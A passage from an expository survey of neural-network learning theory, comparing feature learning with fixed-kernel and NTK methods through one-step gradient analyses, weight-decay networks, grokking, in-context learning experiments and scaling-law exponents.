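How much this helps depends on the step size. Each weight vector has a length of about 1, and if η is of order 1, it moves by only about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. The neurons stay almost at right angles to one another, so Gaussian equivalence still holds. The features then act like linear functions of the input plus noise and cannot fit the nonlinear part of the target. The mean square of the erf target is 0.465, and the best linear function accounts for 0.424 of it, so the excess risk stays above 0.040. The same lower bound applies to random features, the NTK and rotation-invariant kernels in this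 limit.

Ba and colleagues derive an exact formula for the improvement above that floor. If the activation function is odd, a small step lowers the error at any ratio of examples to inputs, but the gain disappears as N/d goes to infinity. Gaussian equivalence holds for any fixed number of small steps, but in their simulations it could fail when training went on longer.

If η is of order √N, each weight vector moves by an amount comparable to its length. With enough examples, neuron j then receives the input

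w_j·x ≈ c_j(u·x) + ξ_j,

where c_j is proportional to a_j and ξ_j is the neuron's random starting response. Averaging over many neurons with the same c removes ξ and leaves a nonlinear function of u·x. If the neurons apply erf, for example, the average of erf(cz + ξ) over a standard normal ξ is erf(cz/√3). Neurons with c near √3 can therefore reproduce the target together. The output weights are random, so some neurons receive roughly the right c for any step size of this order.

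Using this construction, Ba and colleagues prove that the excess risk for the erf target is at most of order d/n, so it falls below 0.040 once n/d is large enough. They also prove an advantage over the kernel floor when both the target and the activation function are tanh. But their theorem for the large step gives only an upper bound, not an error curve, and they did not try to reduce its leading factor of 10. The theorem also requires a smoothed copy of the activation function to fit the target well. Other targets probably need more than one step, even if they depend on a single direction.

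*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) summarises later calculations of what happens after a large step. Moniri and co-authors showed that larger steps can add several special directions to the features, each of which captures a higher-order part of the target. Cui and co-authors described the network after one step as a random features model with one extra direction in its weights, and derived that model's test error. Dandi and co-authors worked out the batch sizes and numbers of steps needed to learn multi-index targets. The error formulas are typically systems of equations that one has to solve numerically, and they are derived for networks with one hidden layer and isotropic inputs.

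### The same step in a deeper network

Bhandarkar and Hanin give up the nonlinearity in order to study depth. In an infinitely wide linear network, one step changes the table of feature kernel values at layer ℓ from K to

K + cKyyᵀK,

where c is proportional to η²(1² + 2² + … + ℓ²). The sum in brackets is 1 for the first layer, 14 for the third and 385 for the tenth, so the same step changes deep layers much more.

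Ridge regression with the new kernel multiplies the old predictions by a constant that is at least 1, and equals 1 if there is no ridge penalty. The step therefore undoes some of the shrinkage the penalty causes, but it also amplifies the noise. *Shrinkage to Infinity* had applied a similar correction by hand to a fit without a penalty.

For isotropic inputs, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that this never beats ordinary ridge regression with its best penalty. An advantage requires a high-variance direction that carries enough of the signal. Suppose n/d = 0.2 and the inputs have variance 11 in one direction and 1 in all others. One step provably helps if the squared coefficient in the high-variance direction is between 0.13 and 0.48 times the noise variance. This comparison covers only nonnegative ridge penalties. For inputs like these, the best penalty can be negative, so ridge regression may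 achieve part of the gain without learning features.

### Weight decay as a search for a few features

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the error of fully trained networks with two special architectures, instead of limiting the number of training steps. Both use weight decay, a ridge penalty on the network's weights.

A diagonal network computes

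a₁w₁x₁ + … + a_dw_dx_d,

apart from a constant factor. It is a linear predictor with coefficients b_i = a_iw_i. Weight decay penalises a_i² + w_i², so a coefficient of 4 costs 17 as 4 × 1 but only 8 as 2 × 2. The equal split is always cheapest, and its cost is 2|b_i|. Training therefore minimises the squared error plus a multiple of Σ|b_i|. Statisticians call this method the LASSO and use it to find solutions in which most coefficients are zero. In Zhao's example with squared coefficients, a tiny starting point led gradient descent to the same kind of solution. Here the penalty does it from any start.

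A quadratic network adds up the squares (w_j·x)² and subtracts their average. Its output depends on the weights only through the d × d matrix S = Σ w_jw_jᵀ. Weight decay penalises Σ‖w_j‖², which is the sum of the eigenvalues of S. Since these eigenvalues cannot be negative, the penalty favours matrices with few nonzero eigenvalues, which correspond to networks that use only a few directions of the input. If the network has at least d neurons, fitting it becomes low-rank matrix estimation.

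In the diagonal network, each fitted coefficient behaves like the true one plus Gaussian noise, moved towards zero by a fixed amount and set to zero if the move would change its sign. If that amount is 0.2 and there is no noise, coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.8, 0.3 and 0. In the quadratic network, the same happens to the eigenvalues of S.

Ridge regression on isotropic inputs would instead shrink all three coefficients by the same factor on average. Doubling the responses would double the fit with a fixed kernel, but it does not do so here. If the threshold stays at 0.2, the fitted coefficients become 1.8, 0.8 and 0.

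### The error of diagonal and quadratic networks

For the error curve, Defilippis and colleagues assume isotropic Gaussian inputs and noisy responses. The target has the same form as the network, and its squared coefficients fall as i^(−τ) with τ above 1. The table gives the excess risk of the diagonal network, omitting constants and logarithms. For the quadratic network, n/d replaces n because S has on the order of d² entries instead of d.

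| Examples | Weak penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| n well below d | n^(−(1−1/τ)) at first, then rising | n^(−(1−1/τ)) |
| n near d | a peak of order c^(−2/3), where c is proportional to the penalty | n^(−(1−1/τ)) |
| n between d and d^τ | d/n | n^(−(1−1/τ)) |
| n above d^τ | d/n | d/n |

A network that learns features can therefore have the same kind of peak as linear regression, and a well-chosen penalty removes it here too. If the penalty is 1,000 times weaker, the peak is 100 times higher.

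With a weak penalty, the error starts to rise long before the peak. For τ = 2, Defilippis and colleagues place the start of the rise in the diagonal network at about (log d)³ examples, which is roughly 800 for d = 10,000. In the quadratic network, the rise starts when n/d is about d^(4/9). For d = 1,000 that is about 22,000 examples, while the peak is at a sample size of order d², or a million. During the rise, the network still learns more of the target's directions, but the noise it fits grows faster.

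Ridge regression and the diagonal network both fit linear functions to the same data, and the best-penalty column shows what the network gains from learning features. With a million inputs, 10,000 examples and τ = 2, ridge regression recovers at most 1% of each coefficient on average, so about 98% of the error remains. For the diagonal network, the rate gives an error of about 1% of the starting value, ignoring constants and logarithms.

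Kernel regression with the best penalty also reaches an exponent of 1 − 1/τ if its eigenvalues follow a power law, fall quickly enough and are in the right order. Putting them in the right order requires advance knowledge of which inputs matter. The diagonal network reaches the same exponent, up to logarithmic factors, without being given the order. This advantage depends on the coordinates, because if the target's coefficients were spread evenly over all the inputs, there would be few large ones to select.

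The quadratic network avoids this limitation because it can find directions not aligned with the inputs. With d = 1,000 and n = 100,000 examples, a rotation-invariant kernel recovers at most about 20% of each quadratic component, which leaves about 64% of the error. For τ = 2, the network's rate is (n/d)^(−1/2), or 0.1.

In the theory of Defilippis and colleagues, large isolated eigenvalues of the trained matrix S correspond to directions the network has learned, and a continuous band of smaller ones corresponds to fitted noise. True directions too weak to stand out from the band are lost. Martin and Mahoney had reported similar patterns in the weight matrices of large networks, including a link between heavy-tailed eigenvalue distributions and good predictions. The theory offers an explanation for these patterns, but only in two very simple architectures.

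The equations come from the theory of approximate message passing and are rigorous when the penalty and the ratio n/d (or n/d² for the quadratic network) stay fixed as the problem grows. Defilippis and colleagues also use them at other scalings, where their accuracy is a conjecture. Simulations with 100 to 800 inputs agreed closely with the predictions, and mathematicians later justified a similar extension for ridge regression. The calculation describes the global minimum of the penalised loss, not the path of gradient descent.

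### A threshold for finding a hidden direction

Training can fail to find a hidden direction even when the data contain enough information. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculate when this happens as n and d grow in proportion. Each gradient step uses all the training examples, and the network has either one neuron or a large number that stays fixed as n and d grow.

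Montanari and Wang's main example is phase retrieval, where the response is y = (u·x)². The response is the same for u·x and −u·x, so no transformation of y is correlated with u·x. They prove that after any fixed number of training steps, the weights are still almost orthogonal to the hidden direction u when d is large. By then the network is already fitting the training examples, but it hasn't learned anything about u.

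Once the gradient has become small, further progress depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. For a single neuron, it is

(1/n) Σ c_ix_ix_iᵀ,

where c_i depends on the response and the current prediction for example i. A negative eigenvalue marks a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so a small movement in that direction grows at each step.

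To see why such a direction can line up with u, suppose the neuron starts near zero, where its activation function is close to z². The experiments use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond. With this activation and loss, c_i = −2 min(y_i, 1). Examples with large responses have the most negative c_i, and their inputs also extend furthest along u, so the average curvature is −1.83 along u but only −1.03 in every other direction.

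With too few examples, random variation hides this difference. The other eigenvalues spread out as in the Marchenko–Pastur law, and some can be as negative as the one for u. Above a critical value of n/d, one eigenvalue separates from the rest, and its eigenvector has a definite overlap with u. Zhang and colleagues used a matrix of the same form as the Hessian to find hidden directions, but they evaluated it at an output of zero. Montanari and Wang evaluate the Hessian after training has started to fit the data.

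The critical ratio depends on the activation function and on how long the neuron has trained:

| Activation function | At the start | After 10 steps | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 |
| 9(1 − e^(−z²/9)), close to z² near zero | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

In both cases, early training raises the number of examples needed. A likely reason is that fitting the examples reduces the errors, which are the source of the Hessian's information about u.

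Montanari and Wang tested these limits with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs and 60 runs at each setting. The share of successful runs rose sharply near n/d = 6 for GeLU and near 3.6 for the other function. The best known algorithm needs a ratio of 0.5, and no method can find the direction below that. For d = 1,000, that is 500 examples, compared with about 6,000 for the GeLU neuron.

The difference arises because the loss and the activation function determine the weights c_i, which need not be optimal. Starting the neuron from the best spectral estimate of u instead of a random point lowered the observed threshold about fivefold, so most of the extra examples are needed to find the direction.

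The theorems about the Hessian account for the weights' dependence on the training data. They hold after any fixed number of steps, but the overlap takes a number of steps proportional to log d to grow from tiny to large. In February 2026, Montanari and Wang described proving that the same threshold governs this longer training as an open problem. For now, the evidence for the link is a heuristic argument and the simulations.

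### Grokking

The same calculation helps explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts new data well only much later. In one run with 5,000 inputs and n/d = 17.5, a GeLU neuron's training loss fell while its test loss stayed near its starting value. After about 80 steps, the neuron turned towards u and the test loss dropped.

The delay depends on how quickly the overlap with u grows. At d = 5,000, a random start has an overlap of about 0.014, so the overlap has to grow 35-fold to reach 0.5. This takes about 73 steps at 5% growth per step, but about 360 steps at 1%. Close to the threshold, the informative eigenvalue is barely separated from the others, so growth is slow.

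Montanari and Wang's runs followed this pattern. At n/d = 10, the change came after about 300 steps, and at n/d = 15, after about 100. At n/d = 5, below the threshold, it never came. At n/d = 50, the neuron learned quickly, and training and test loss were nearly equal because it could not overfit much with that many examples.

Grokking in this model requires a direction that is hard to find and a sample size moderately above the threshold. Researchers have also reported grokking in larger networks and on other tasks, but this calculation does not show that it has the same cause there.

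### Learning first and overfitting later

The order is reversed when the hidden direction is easy to find. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies a wide network trained on a noisy single-index target with a linear part. Both layers are trained, starting from mean-field scaling. The number of inner weights, Nd, is proportional to the number of examples, with about 3.3 weights per example in the main illustration.

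They find three phases, with time measured so that the first has the same length at every width:

- For times of order 1, the network learns the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together, with almost no gap between them.
- Between 1 and N, the training error falls slowly. The test error stays roughly constant, though it need not change in one direction only.
- From times of order N, the network fits the noise. Its training error goes to zero, while its test error rises to that of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data.

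Montanari and Urbani call the last change feature unlearning. As it occurs, the typical size of the output weights grows from order 1 to order √N. Under mean-field scaling, the initial size favours feature learning. Growth to order √N raises the output scale to the level at which wide networks train lazily, and the network can then fit the noise.

In these time units, a network that is 100 times wider starts to overfit about 100 times later. Stopping at any point in the long middle phase would keep the learned direction and avoid most of the overfitting. A kernel can describe a network's final test error even if its features changed a lot and became useful earlier in training.

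This account is less rigorous than the Hessian calculation. Montanari and Urbani treat the network's error on each example as a random function of the weights and replace it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. Their equations become exact for this substitute model as n and d grow, and they report that the model describes real networks well. They also prove two simpler results that support the account, including a lower bound on the time before overfitting.

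### A kernel and a feature learner on the same task

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares a model that uses a fixed kernel with one that learns features. In-context learning means that a trained model learns a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Here each prompt contains L examples of a single-index target and a new input x₀, whose response the model has to predict. The hidden direction differs from task to task.

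Both models use a simple form of attention, the operation with which language models combine information from different parts of their input. The feature learner first forms the average

t = (1/L) Σ y_ix_i

over the examples in the prompt. This is the same estimate of the hidden direction that appeared in the first gradient step. The model then predicts g(x₀ᵀWt), where W is a trained d × d matrix and g is a trained function of one variable. The kernel learner passes every input through a fixed list of D nonlinear features before it takes the average, and then uses a trained D × D matrix with no function afterwards.

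In the experiments, d is 32 and the kernel's features are all 559 linear and quadratic components. The target is 0.87z + 0.35(z² − 1), where z = u·x, so the kernel's features can represent it exactly. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

As the number of training prompts grows, both models show double descent. The feature learner's error peaks near d² = 1,024 prompts and the kernel learner's near D², or about 312,000, which are the numbers of entries in their matrices. In the experiments, the feature learner first fits W while g is still the identity function, which is linear regression with d² coefficients. Both peaks therefore follow the usual rule for linear regression, that error peaks when the number of training examples is close to the number of coefficients. Training g afterwards makes the feature learner's peak much smaller but does not remove it.

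The next table is for 24 different training tasks and prompts with 1,024 examples each. Gu and colleagues measured the error on tasks from training, which they call memorisation, and the error on new tasks. The last row is a theoretical limit.

| Training prompts | Feature learner, training tasks | Kernel learner, training tasks | Feature learner, new tasks | Kernel learner, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
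| 36,864 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.421 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.046 | 0.037 | 0.354 | 0.657 |
| unlimited | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.357 | 0.671 |

With 36,864 prompts, the feature learner is past its peak and the kernel learner has not reached its own. The feature learner does better on both measures. With 1.2 million prompts, the kernel learner is better on the training tasks but still much worse on new ones. The small number of tasks is probably the main reason. The 24 hidden directions cover most of the feature learner's 32 dimensions, but only a small part of the kernel learner's 559.

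More prompts do not help with this, because they repeat the same 24 tasks. According to the theory, a larger pool of tasks removes the kernel's advantage in memorisation. The kernel learner predicts new tasks better only when there are few prompts and the feature learner's error is near its peak.

Gu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training prompts and tasks, the kernel learner needs on the order of d^k examples in each prompt to recover the degree-k part of the target. The feature learner recovers all degrees together once each prompt has on the order of d examples. For this target and ten noiseless examples per input dimension, the limiting errors are 0.14 for the feature learner and 0.34 for the kernel learner, which has not yet learned any of the quadratic part.

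The kernel learner does have one advantage in that limit. Longer prompts at test time always improve its predictions, but they can make the feature learner's worse because its function g was fitted to prompts of the training length.

The result about prompt length is a theorem, but the predictions for a limited number of training prompts rely on the replica method and an assumed Gaussian equivalence. Those predictions matched the experiments closely. The model learns features only in a limited sense, because it learns one matrix and one function of a single variable, in separate stages, and its architecture already assumes that a single direction matters.

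### Depth and real data

In all the nonlinear networks above, at most one layer of features changes during training, so none of these calculations describes how a deep nonlinear network can build features out of other learned features. Bhandarkar and Hanin analyze a deep network, but it computes only linear functions and is trained for a single step.

The inputs are also much simpler than images or text. Most of the calculations use isotropic inputs, which have the same variance in every direction, and the targets depend on a few hidden directions or have coefficients that follow a chosen power law. In real data, the directions that matter for the target may be those with high variance, which a fixed kernel can exploit.

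Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) give an example of what is missing in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. In their model, a simple rule determines most of the training labels, and the rest are random facts to be memorised. For Gaussian inputs, they calculate how well linear models, random features and kernels can learn the rule and memorise the facts at the same time. A stronger ridge penalty can improve predictions on new data but cause the model to memorise fewer of the facts.

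In experiments on a task built from CIFAR-10 images, fixed kernels showed the same trade-off. Features learned by deeper networks reduced it substantially, letting the model recall the facts and also predict new labels better. An exact theory covers the kernels, at least for Gaussian inputs, but Farné and colleagues had to measure the improvement from the deeper networks.

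## How far do kernel predictions miss on real data?

In 2022 experiments on two image tasks, the test error of trained convolutional networks fell faster with additional data than the error of their NTKs. Earlier comparisons had often found that networks and kernels performed similarly, and in some the kernel did better. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the amount of data, the architecture and the learning rate, but for some targets a fixed kernel is the better choice.

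### Why one training set size is not enough

A kernel can be more accurate than a neural network on a small training set but less accurate on a larger one. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019) compares the accuracy of ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, with that of convolutional NTKs, the kernels of infinitely wide convolutional networks.

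| Training images | ResNet-34 | 5-layer kernel | 14-layer kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 33.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% |
| 640 | 41.7% | 41.2% | 42.6% |
| 1,280 | 49.1% | 47.2% | 48.9% |

At 640 images, whether the network or the kernel had the lower error depended on the kernel's depth. At 1,280, the network had a lower error than both kernels, but its lead over the deeper one was smaller than the spread between runs. The rates of improvement are more informative. Between 320 and 1,280 images, the network's error fell by 24% and the 14-layer kernel's by 19%, so the network was improving faster even while it was behind.

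If the test error falls as n^(−b), the exponent b measures how fast it falls. Tuning that cuts the error by a tenth at every n lowers the whole curve but doesn't change b. A difference in exponents also matters more as n grows, whereas a gap of a few percentage points at one size may be gone at the next. However, estimating an exponent takes many training runs over a wide range of sizes.

### The exponents measured in 2022

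*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compares a small convolutional network with two kernel models, all trained to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large collection of artificial images. The finite-width NTK is the kernel of that network at its random starting weights, and the infinite-width NTK is the limit of that kernel as the number of channels grows.

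All three models used the same squared loss and optimiser, and the best stopping time. The network used the scaling that makes very wide networks lazy, so the three models would coincide at infinite width. Any difference between them therefore comes from finite width.

| Model | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-width NTK | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
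| Network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The last column assumes a pure power law. The curves that Vyas and colleagues fitted also allow the error to level off at large n, which affects the exponents. The network's error was 15.0% with 500 images and 4.1% with 64,000, and a straight line between these points on logarithmic axes has a slope of only 0.27. The second decimal place of the exponents therefore means little, but the gap between the network and the kernels is much larger than a difference in that decimal place.

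A repeat of the comparison used photographs of house numbers from SVHN, and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The exponents were 0.19 for the finite-width NTK, 0.22 for the infinite-width NTK and 0.28 for the network. The network did better even on small training sets, unlike in the comparison on dogs and horses.

The next table shows the network's exponent on the dogs and horses under other training choices. The infinite-width NTK's exponent was 0.213 in every case except training without early stopping, where it was 0.219.

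| Change to the network or its training | Network's exponent |
|---|---|
| None (64 channels in the first layer) | 0.307 |
| 16 channels | 0.276 |
| 1,024 channels | 0.279 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Full-batch gradient descent | 0.294 |
| No momentum | 0.310 |
| No early stopping (512 channels) | 0.292 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |

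Vyas and colleagues also ruled out some mundane explanations for why the kernels did worse. Solving the kernel regression directly with the best ridge penalty gave worse predictions than gradient descent with early stopping, so a lack of regularisation was not the cause. They ran the kernels at higher numerical precision than the networks, but training a network at the higher precision slightly improved its results. Subtracting the network's starting output, as the theory requires, made almost no difference.

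### Very small steps and very wide networks

The important exception is the last row of the table, where the learning rate is 1,000 times lower and the network's exponent falls between those of the two kernels. Most of the network's advantage on this task therefore depends on taking reasonably large steps, although NTK theory describes training with very small ones. On 4,000 images, a network trained this slowly predicted worse than the infinite-width NTK but better than the finite-width one.

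It isn't clear whether the network would still have an advantage over the kernels at even smaller learning rates, because the image experiments required too much compute to take further. Vyas and colleagues could reach the small-learning-rate limit only on an artificial task with 30 noisy inputs, where the label was the product of two of them. On that task, the network's error stopped changing as the learning rate fell, and it remained below the error of either kernel. Larger learning rates lowered it further.

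With a fixed training set of 4,000 images, adding channels steadily reduced the finite-width NTK's error toward that of the infinite-width kernel. The network's error fell at first, then rose toward the infinite-width kernel's error from below. With 1,000 digits, Vyas and colleagues could train networks with up to 4,096 channels, and the network's error rose more sharply.

In the random features model, more width always helps past the interpolation threshold. In the real network under this scaling, more width also raises the output scale s, so the features change less. On these tasks, the loss of feature learning eventually outweighs the gain from averaging out the random starting weights, and wider networks do worse. Mean-field scaling keeps s fixed, so this explanation does not predict the same decline there.

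The kernel description is provably accurate only when the network's width is much larger than the number of training examples. Vyas and colleagues point out that nearly all networks in use are far narrower than that, even though they have enough weights to fit their data.

### Kernels taken from trained networks

One can also compute the NTK at a network's weights after training. This after-kernel contains what the network has learned about the task. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n images, extracted its after-kernel and fitted that kernel to the same images. The kernel's error was very close to the network's at every n, which agrees with earlier work by Long and by Paccolat and co-authors. In this sense the network still behaves like a kernel method, but its kernel depends on the data.

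After-kernels extracted from networks trained on between 500 and 1,024,000 images were each fitted to just 500 images. Their error kept falling across this whole range as the networks' training sets grew.

They then held the after-kernel fixed and varied the number of images used to fit it. The exponent was 0.103 for an after-kernel from a network trained on 16,000 images and 0.097 for one from a network trained on 64,000. Both are lower than the untrained kernel's exponent. A lower exponent here does not mean a worse kernel, because the after-kernels already predict well when fitted to few images and so improve less with more. But no single after-kernel follows the network's curve, because a network trained on more data also learns better features.

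During training on 64,000 images, the network's kernel hardly changed for the first 140 batches, less than half a pass through the data, and the network closely followed its linearisation. After that, the error of a model fitted with the current kernel fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, and kept falling until the network fitted more than 95% of its training images.

Fort and co-authors, and separately Long, had earlier described a rapid change in the first few epochs followed by a much slower phase. Vyas and colleagues consider their measurements compatible with that work. An error that falls as a power of time appears to drop quickly and then flatten when plotted on linear axes, even though no separate slow phase has begun.

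Vyas and colleagues tried adding the second-order term of the expansion around the starting weights, but the resulting model still did not match the network's exponent.

### Comparisons that favoured kernels

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, April 2019) gave the first efficient way to compute convolutional NTKs exactly. The kernel of an 11-layer network reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 10 points better than any earlier fixed kernel. Finite networks of the same architecture, trained without batch normalisation or data augmentation, did only 5 or 6 points better than the kernel. At the time, this looked like evidence that kernels capture most of what such networks do.

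On small data sets the kernel did even better. In their October 2019 paper, Arora and colleagues tested NTKs of fully connected networks on 90 small classification tasks from the standard UCI repository. The NTK averaged 81.95% accuracy, compared with 81.56% for random forests (averages over many decision trees) and about 81% for the corresponding finite networks. The network and the NTK were within 5 percentage points of each other on every task.

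One proposed explanation for the kernel's lower error on small datasets is that its predictions vary less. A finite network's predictions depend on its random starting weights, but this variation averages out in an infinitely wide network.

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a larger set of comparisons in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. Kernels predicted better than finite fully connected networks but worse than finite convolutional ones. Large learning rates and weight decay broke the match between finite and infinite networks, while the average of several finite networks behaved more like the infinite one. The kernel of the random features model often beat the NTK.

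These results can be reconciled with those of Vyas and colleagues. The networks that lost to kernels were fully connected or trained on few examples, whereas Vyas and colleagues compared kernels with convolutional networks trained on up to 64,000 images. The learning-rate results also agree, because the network's exponent in the 2022 experiments fell to the kernels' level when the learning rate was very small. A gap of 5 or 6 points on the full CIFAR-10 training set is compatible with a substantial difference in exponents if the kernel does better on small training sets.

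### Changing only the output scale

A cleaner experiment keeps the architecture and the data fixed and changes only the output scale s. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, using ReLU networks with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer. The target was a polynomial of the input's projection onto a single direction. For every combination of scale and sample size, they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 random starts.

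At large s, the networks were always worse than the infinite-width NTK. Most of the gap came from the randomness of the starting weights, and averaging the predictions of 20 networks removed much of it. At small s, where features change more, the networks did better than the NTK over an intermediate range of sample sizes. With enough data they also became worse than the NTK, but at larger sample sizes than the lazy, large-s networks did.

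Initialisation starts to matter at the sample size where the variance from the starting weights equals the infinite-width NTK's error. For this target, that error falls as 1/n², while the variance is of order 1/N, so the two are equal when n is proportional to √N. A network 100 times wider therefore reaches this point with 10 times as many examples. In the experiments, the sample size at which initialisation accounted for half of the error grew roughly as √N. On real data, the error falls more slowly, so a wide network can use far more examples before its starting weights become the main source of error. If the error falls as 1/√n, for example, that sample size is proportional to N².

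This suggests caution about comparisons with a finite-width NTK. Such a kernel carries noise from its random initialization, so a network may outperform it as much because of that noise as because of feature learning. Vyas and colleagues avoid this problem by including the infinite-width kernel, which doesn't have this noise and still has a lower exponent than the network.

Atanasov and colleagues also trained wide residual networks on CIFAR images, and again the networks that learned features did better than the lazy ones. They note that earlier work was mixed. Fort and colleagues had found lazy training worse, but Geiger and colleagues, and separately Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, had reported tasks on which it was better.

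### When learned features hurt

Feature learning can make predictions worse, as the earlier two-input network shows. Lazy training gave it the coefficients (0.2, 0.4), while feature learning with s = 0.001 gave (0.021, 0.489). If the true coefficients are (0.2, 0.4), the lazy fit is exact and the feature-learning fit has a squared coefficient error of 0.04. If the true coefficients are instead (0, 0.5), the error is 0.05 for the lazy fit and 0.0006 for the feature-learning fit.

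Feature learning here is a preference for solutions that rely on few inputs, and it reduces accuracy when the target uses many of them. Petrini and co-authors gave a similar explanation in 2022 for the poor results of fully connected networks on images. They argued that learning features makes the representation sparse, and so less smooth, which is harmful when the target changes little along some directions of the input. For instance, a small deformation of a photograph should not change its label.

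A convolutional network already treats shifted copies of a pattern alike, so sparse features may hurt it less. This would fit the 2020 results, in which only the fully connected networks performed worse than their kernels. But that comparison did not isolate the effect of smoothness, and other differences between the architectures could also explain the results.

### Scaling laws with fixed features

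Neural scaling laws are power laws that relate a network's loss to its size, its data and its training time. For language models, Hoffmann and co-authors proposed the form

loss = c₁t^(−r₁) + c₂p^(−r₂) + constant

in 2022, where t is the number of training steps and p the number of parameters. Models with fixed features reproduce such curves, which is one reason to take kernels seriously as a theory of large networks.

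Suppose again that the kernel's eigenvalues fall as i^(−α) and the target's squared coefficients as i^(−τ). After t steps of gradient descent, a model with fixed features has learned the modes whose eigenvalues are above about 1/t, which are the first t^(1/α). A model with p random features can represent only about p modes, however long it trains. If the task is not too easy, the modes that remain contribute an error of about

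t^(−(τ−1)/α) or p^(−(τ−1)),

whichever is larger. The exponent for the number of examples comes from a similar count.

According to Atanasov and colleagues, Bahri and co-authors (2021) distinguished two kinds of scaling. In one, a single resource limits which modes the model can resolve, and the exponent depends on the kernel. In the other, the data set is fixed, and the gap between the error and its infinite-width value shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the width N grows. Kramp and colleagues credit Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) with analyzing linear regression with power-law eigenvalues and a ridge penalty, and Paquette and co-authors with calculating how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training time in random features models.

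These models reproduce the shape of the curves but not always their exponents. In experiments by Vyas and colleagues and earlier work by Bordelon and co-authors, networks that learned features improved faster than fixed-feature theory predicted.

Many researchers have looked to the data to explain the power law in the eigenvalues. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested this explanation by training transformers to predict random walks on graphs. The loss followed power laws even when the correlations in the data did not. This counts against the idea that the power law must come from the data, but it doesn't rule out fixed kernels, because a kernel can have power-law eigenvalues even on uniform data, as the NTK does for points spread evenly around a circle.

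### When feature learning improves the exponent

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) extends the fixed-feature calculation to a model whose kernel changes, a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the eigenfunctions of the initial infinite-width NTK. The first layer selects p random combinations of these eigenfunctions. Training can change how strongly the model weights these combinations, but it cannot add new ones. Training uses a new batch of examples at every step.

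The result depends on how hard the task is for the initial kernel, measured by

δ = (τ − 1)/α.

A small δ means that much of the target lies in modes with small eigenvalues. To represent the target exactly, a kernel method needs coefficients whose squares sum to Σ v_i²/λ_i, which is finite only if δ is above 1. Bordelon and colleagues call tasks with δ below 1 hard and report that real data sets usually fall in this group.

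For a large model and large batches, the test error falls as t^(−χ), where

χ = δ if δ is above 1, and

χ = 2δ/(1 + δ) if δ is below 1.

A lazy model has χ = δ in both cases. Feature learning therefore leaves the exponent of an easy task unchanged, although it can still lower the error by a constant factor. For a hard task, it raises the exponent by a factor of less than two, for example from 0.5 to 0.67 at δ = 0.5 and from 0.1 to 0.18 at δ = 0.1.

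A short calculation explains the formula:

1. On a hard task no finite set of coefficients fits the target, so the weights keep growing during training, and the kernel grows with them. In the model it grows as t^(1−χ).
2. How far the model has learned mode i depends on λ_i multiplied by the kernel's growth added up over time, which is proportional to λ_i·t^(2−χ).
3. The model has therefore learned the modes with eigenvalues above about t^(−(2−χ)), and the rest leave an error of t^(−δ(2−χ)).
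4. This must equal t^(−χ), so χ = δ(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2δ/(1 + δ).

If δ is above 1, the weights settle down and the kernel stops growing, so the lazy exponent returns.

Step 3 also applies to the training times that Karkada and colleagues measured for single polynomials, which grew as λ^(−1/2) instead of 1/λ. Until a network learns its only mode, its error hardly falls, so χ is close to zero. Learning a mode with eigenvalue λ then takes a time of about λ^(−1/2), which matches their measurements.

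The speed of feature learning affects when the faster decline begins, but not its exponent. At δ = 0.5, halving this speed makes the faster decline begin eight times later. A network can therefore look lazy for a long time and still reach the faster decline.

The next table gives the exponents for hard tasks, with an example for α = 1.5 and δ = 0.5. Computation is the number of parameters times the number of steps, with the best split between the two.

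| Limiting resource | Fixed features | Learned features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | δ | 2δ/(1 + δ) | 0.50 and 0.67 |
| Parameters | αδ | αδ | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Computation | αδ/(α + 1) | 2αδ/(α(1 + δ) + 2) | 0.30 and 0.35 |

The exponent for parameters stays the same because training cannot take the model outside its original p features, but the best way to divide computation between model size and training steps changes. In the example, with 100 times more computation, the model should be about 6 times larger and trained for 16 times as many steps if the features are fixed, or about 9 times larger and trained for 11 times as many steps if they are learned.

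### Testing the formula on nonlinear networks

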